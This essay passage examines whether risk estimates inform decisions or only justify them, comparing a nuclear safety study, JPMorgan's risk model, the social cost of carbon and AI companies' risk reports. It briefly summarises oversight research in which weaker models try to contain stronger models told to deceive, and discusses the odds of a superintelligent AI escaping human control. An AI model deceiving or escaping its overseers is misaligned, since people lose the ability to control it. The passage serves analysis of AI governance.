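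The table applies these questions to four cases. Each case has to be judged against a particular decision: whether to keep licensing reactors, whether to let JPMorgan's traders keep their position, whether to loosen limits on power plants in 2017, and whether to keep Anthropic's models on the market in the summer of 2026.

| Question | WASH-1400 | JPMorgan's new model | Social cost of carbon, 2017 | Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
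|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before choice? | No, regulators were already licensing reactors | Partly: work began in 2011, but the bank adopted the model during the breach | No, the order to review the rules came first | No, it covered models already in use |
| Threshold fixed first? | Only an informal staff goal | Yes, but executives raised it | Yes, benefits should exceed costs | Yes, but Anthropic narrowed it a week before the assessment |
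| Equal checking? | Mostly: reviewers found errors in both directions, but some never saw the summary | No, the bank rushed the lower figure through and doubted the higher one | Unclear | Partly: Anthropic corrected an earlier verdict, and METR reviewed two sections |
| Uncertainty in the summary? | Too little | No, a single dollar figure | Partly: separate figures for two discount rates | No, the public version left out a key doubt |
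| Did a revision move the decision? | Apparently not | Yes, it ended the breach | Rarely, for federal rules | Unclear |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because JPMorgan, the only one of the four with a clear yes to the last question, is also the most obvious case of people getting the number they wanted. The bank had a limit and acted on the new figure, but the office that wanted to keep trading was also finishing the model that produced it. That office was in a similar position to the prosecutor, but JPMorgan's risk managers, unlike the judge, did not understand how the test worked.

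The answers for WASH-1400 would be different if the decision were which valve to repair. The engineers who dealt with the faulty check valve had the study before they acted, and it changed what they did. An overall verdict that the study was "used as justification" would leave this out.

The answers about carbon would change less if the table covered other administrations' higher estimates. Hahn and Ritz found little evidence that the Obama administration's figure had changed federal rules either, although New York's nuclear subsidy did depend on it.

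Anthropic's report is the hardest to classify. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a computer security post on the blog rud.is, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed that these filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its February verdict for the worse. A company that only wanted its reports to reassure people would have had little reason to publish this. But Anthropic also told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work, while in the private version, it said a higher figure was plausible. The company seems to have been guarded about some unwelcome findings even though it published others, and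 it is difficult to name a decision that followed from the change in rating.

People who quote high estimates do no better on some of these questions. A lower figure from Dario Amodei would probably not have stopped the nonprofits from suing the five AI companies. A reader of their complaint could also easily miss that the figure it quotes covers outcomes much milder than extinction.

### Where the tests fail

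Laws that require companies to publish their assessments make publicity much less informative. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary whether or not the assessment affected anything. Boswell's publicity indicator would then suggest legitimising use at all of them, including those that acted on what they found. The timing of an assessment can mislead in the same way if the company has to write one every few months. Observers can still look at what companies do beyond the legal minimum, such as which findings they put in a press release.

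Decisions with several sufficient reasons cause a deeper problem. Suppose a fuel-economy rule would cost $1 billion, save drivers $1.2 billion in fuel and prevent $0.5 billion of climate damage. The rule passes a cost-benefit test with or without the climate figure, so by the strict test that figure didn't inform the decision. A second rule with the same benefits but a cost of $1.5 billion would pass only because of the climate figure. Officials who treated both rules the same way would appear to use the estimate in one case and ignore it in the other.

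Officials' decisions across many cases, especially close ones, can help show whether they really use the figure. If they reject rules that fall just short, the figure probably influences their decisions, even when fuel savings alone would have been enough to justify a rule. This test is harder to apply to AI companies, which make only a few major releases a year and seldom publish all their reasons. If a company holds back a dangerous model that it also lacks the computers to run for millions of customers, outsiders can't tell whether the danger alone would have stopped the release.

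Some estimates confirm a plan because the plan was good. An engineer who checks a well-designed bridge should usually find that it will stand. A company may also fix problems as its testers find them, so nothing is left to object to when it writes the formal assessment. The assessment then looks like a formality, even though the testing behind it changed the product.

A long run of favourable results can be uninformative. If honest assessors would object to 2 percent of releases, there is a 36 percent chance that they would approve 50 in a row (0.98^50). If they would object to 20 percent, the chance of even ten approvals in a row is only 11 percent (0.8^10). Whether a perfect record is suspicious therefore depends on how often honest assessors would object, and nobody knows that rate for frontier AI.

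Answering any of the documentary questions also requires records. Historians know what James Ramey wanted from WASH-1400 because a colleague wrote it down in a notebook. The details of JPMorgan's model came out because the bank lost $6.2 billion and the Senate investigated. Cases with good records are mostly ones that ended in a scandal or a long political fight, so they can't show how often estimates are used as justification. The slow influence that Weiss described may never appear in the records. Both problems probably make justification look more common than it is.

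Secrecy is a particular obstacle with AI because the most informative evidence may be commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic let METR and an internal review team read the text it removed and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. METR also received drafts with and without that text. Assessors with this kind of access could compare an early draft with the published summary, or find out whether a release date was set before testing began. They could then publish their findings without revealing the evidence.

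The assessors could learn more if the company gave them a dated note before each assessment, stating what it planned to do and what result would change that plan. A determined company could still get around this by naming a result that it knew its tests would never produce, so the assessors would have to judge whether the tests could produce it.

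## Is it wrong to use a risk estimate as a justification?

Using a risk estimate as a justification isn't always wrong. Suppose a minister bans a type of AI model to please a party donor, then commissions an honest assessment, which finds that the ban will probably save thousands of lives. The assessment played no part in the decision, but it is still a good reason for the ban, and anyone the ban affects can read it and look for mistakes. But they can't rely on the minister's next decision, because the minister would have imposed this ban whatever the assessment found. People who object to using estimates as justifications disagree about what makes it wrong.

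### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have a duty to justify what they do, and that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since anyone can ignore them. People can't ignore a law, so they are entitled to know where the probability behind it came from. That explanation has to start with the forecaster, because an official who has only the number can't give it.

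By this standard, an unexplained p(doom) can't justify a law even if it is accurate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that the answer depends on who gives it. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put them at 99 percent or more, and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01 percent. A minister who quotes either man without his reasoning tells citizens whom the government believes but gives them no argument to check.

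The duty is heavier when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would require the people who benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using extinction forecasts. They would also let governments use forecasts of AI's economic effects to prepare for disruption, because less is at stake.

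In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He reasons that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. The 0.1 is a supposition, and if the true reduction were one in a billion, the expected number would be about eight. This doesn't matter much for Gowers, who says he doesn't know how worried to be and is offering only his own time. A legislature that spent public money on the same argument should give taxpayers some reason to believe the 0.1 figure.

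Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof only on people who want restrictions, which is the weak point in their argument. This assumes that leaving AI companies alone needs no justification. But a company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and a government that allows this has made a choice on their behalf. A reasonable person can reject the belief that the risk is negligible as easily as the belief that it is 10 percent. A presumption in favour of liberty usually covers only conduct that doesn't endanger others, and the dispute is about whether AI development does. The duty to explain seems sound if it applies to both sides and is stricter for anyone whose preferred policy would do more harm or be harder to reverse if they were wrong.

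### Value choices in technical language

Khlaaf and West, following Starr, object instead to experts deciding how much danger other people should accept. Calling a risk "acceptable" involves both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much to accept. Specialists may be best placed to make the estimate, but the limit depends on what everyone stands to gain and who would be harmed. If a company's assessors rate a risk as "low", readers may not know whether they mean that the harm is improbable or that the product is worth the risk.

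Risk estimates are hard to separate from value judgments, because producing an estimate involves value judgments too. Anyone who calculates the social cost of carbon has to choose a discount rate, which partly reflects how much people today should care about people in the future. Someone who tests an AI model has to decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that it has a dangerous ability. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, so choosing a standard requires a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

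Requiring estimates to be free of values would rule out all of them. A more workable rule is that analysts should disclose the choices that matter and show how different choices would change the result, as American officials did when they published carbon costs at several discount rates. Under that rule, a minister could say "the risk is half a percent, and we think the benefits are worth it", although many voters might disagree, but could not say that scientists had found the risk acceptable, because that is a political decision.

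### The civilising force of hypocrisy

The political theorist Jon Elster gives a reason to welcome even insincere justifications. In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), he compares the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789 to 1791. Delegates with purely selfish aims still found it useful to appeal to the common good. Elster calls the effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers who need an argument that others could accept may end up asking for less than they wanted. Once they have appealed to a principle, they also look opportunistic if they abandon it when it stops helping them.

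Elster's earlier essay *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995) discusses negotiators who disguise threats as warnings. For example, an AI company that plans to leave a state if a law passes might say instead that the law will drive the industry away. A threat depends only on the company's power to carry it out, but a warning is a claim about the world, so legislators can ask for evidence and find out later whether it was true.

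Risk estimates have sometimes constrained the organizations that used them. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted reassurance from WASH-1400 but ended up publishing an unwelcome meltdown probability. Because Anthropic had made its threshold for faster AI progress public, METR could hold the company to it.

But people can often rewrite the principle, as Anthropic did when it narrowed that threshold and JPMorgan's executives did when they raised their risk limit. They can also drop a justification and keep the policy, as President Trump did after calling the danger from AI a hoax. Elster's effect is probably strongest when the speaker can't change the terms alone and somebody else is keeping a record. It is weaker when there are many estimates to choose from, because a hypocrite can find a respectable number for almost any position instead of moderating it.

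Holding people to their estimates also has a downside. If lawsuits like the one against the five AI companies lead executives to keep their estimates private, the public will have less to examine.

### Two kinds of 25 percent

If a justification is legitimate only when people can examine the reasons behind it, a single probability is a poor way to provide those reasons. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

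Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen.

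The same calculation works for an expert on AI. The expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and what they don't know. Lohn gets the probability by dividing the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against. These two experts both arrive at 25 percent:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Evidence against | 0.75 | 0.003 |
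| Unknown | 0 | 0.996 |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

Two experts could both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent for very different reasons. Expert A understands the danger as well as anyone could, while Expert B knows almost nothing and relies on a little evidence that happens to lean three to one against catastrophe. A government that has to act today might treat the two estimates alike, but the difference matters a lot if it can wait, because research could completely change B's estimate and can't improve on A's. A citizen would also have much better grounds for rejecting a law based on B's estimate than one based on A's.

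Lohn also shows that people can agree about the evidence for catastrophe and still disagree enormously about its probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 sceptical and worried people, the worried group's estimate was 25 percent, 250 times the sceptical group's 0.1 percent. Both figures are compatible with a belief of 0.05 percent. In that case the groups would be disagreeing about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked them about it, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

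The estimates also depend on how an analyst treats the unknown. B's 25 percent comes from leaving the unknown part out of the calculation. An analyst who split it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would report about 50 percent. The problem gets worse when experts' estimates are combined. Suppose two experts put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.15 and 0.2. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If both treat the rest as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent and another gives 3 percent. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming.

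Lohn's method would also give campaigners more numbers to pick from. One side could quote B's plausibility of 99.7 percent and the other B's belief of 0.1 percent, and both would be quoting the same expert accurately. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may encourage more aggressive policies. The two questions seem more useful than the arithmetic, because an expert who answers them has to describe evidence that others can check.

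### The Compton constant

Another proposal is to make AI companies calculate the danger themselves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use the term *Compton constant* for the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. They had weaker AI models try to catch or contain stronger ones in simple games, and the weaker models generally did worse as the gap in ability grew. They describe this as a small first step, since the games were simplified and the models were deceptive only because they were told to be.

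Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the four researchers, wants companies to do such calculations for their own systems. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Tegmark's own calculation put the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90 percent, and he hopes that results from several companies would create political pressure for safety measures. He has campaigned to slow AI development since 2023, so he is partly planning to use the estimates to substantiate a position he already holds. That isn't wrong if the calculation could also contradict that position. The companies would have a strong interest in low figures.

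The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who directed part of the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, told the story in a 1991 interview published in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists whether an atomic explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely", and a colleague later ruled it out in more detail.

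The famous three-in-a-million figure first appeared in 1959, in a magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton told Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less". In this account, three in a million is the highest risk Compton would accept, which makes it a value choice. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the figure as Compton's condition for going ahead, but adds that the reality was more mundane.

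Later writers treated the limit as a finding. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the probability that scientists had calculated. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability, that ignition was "simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The figure has also changed. Horgan and the Guardian report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* both give one in three million. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher. They call the story apocryphal but still write that the estimate made Compton support the first bomb test. Bethe recalled that Compton never saw the calculations.

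Bethe seems to have grown more certain over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that the burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, but it also recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Later calculations confirmed the conclusion. The physicists were reassured by an argument about energy that other physicists could check, and they didn't need a probability. AI companies have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, so naming a risk estimate after Compton would make it seem as well founded as the physicists' calculation, which had much stronger support.

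Engels and colleagues point out that even an accurate Compton constant wouldn't be enough to judge the danger, because companies would run the same risk repeatedly. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 1 percent chance of escaping control for good, and a new one arrives every six months. The chance that people are still in control falls to half after about 69 generations, or 34 years. If the risk is 10 percent each time, it falls to half in a little over three years. A company that reported only the figure for its latest model would leave out how often it planned to take the risk.

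### Who estimates and who decides

Companies would be less tempted to choose convenient figures if someone else made the estimates, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues recommend outside assessors. Britain's climate policy is an encouraging example. The Climate Change Committee publishes its advice and Parliament decides, so anyone could see when the committee changed its advice and why.

Formally separating risk assessors from decision-makers isn't enough, because whoever sets the rules of evidence can still influence the answer, as in the European dispute over pesticides and bees. Separation can also help politicians avoid responsibility by saying the experts left them no choice. It works better if the decision-makers publish their instructions to the assessors, state their own risk limit, and can't stop the assessors from publishing.

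The assessors should also publish their disagreements, as METR did when its staff were divided over Anthropic's threshold. Readers learned more from this than they would have from a single verdict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1979 decision to send out the Lewis report with WASH-1400 served the same purpose. Opponents will quote the dissenters, which is a real drawback, but hiding bad news can do more harm, as the Atomic Energy Commission found after it withheld its updated accident study.

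### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often leave out the range around an estimate because they fear seeming incompetent. Earlier research gave them some grounds for this fear. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 8 to 20 percent of people took a range as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, though 25 to 49 percent took it as a sign of honesty and competence.

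van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

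The vague sentence lowered trust much more than the range did. Average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21.

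On the BBC site, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. In an experiment on migration, a more divisive subject, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall but did not react differently to the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with Covid-19 statistics in a survey of 10,519 people.

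All of these experiments used facts about the present, and most of the ranges were narrow. The closest to an AI forecast was a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, yet people trusted the number about as much with the range as without it. They had less trust when they saw only the range. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 spanned a factor of 48, and nobody knows how readers would react to a range that wide.

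A small loss of trust in the number isn't necessarily bad, since people should rely less on an uncertain estimate. Officials mostly fear losing trust in themselves, and the experiments suggest that publishing a range does little to reduce it. A company that wants only to look honest could therefore publish a range too and lose very little trust.
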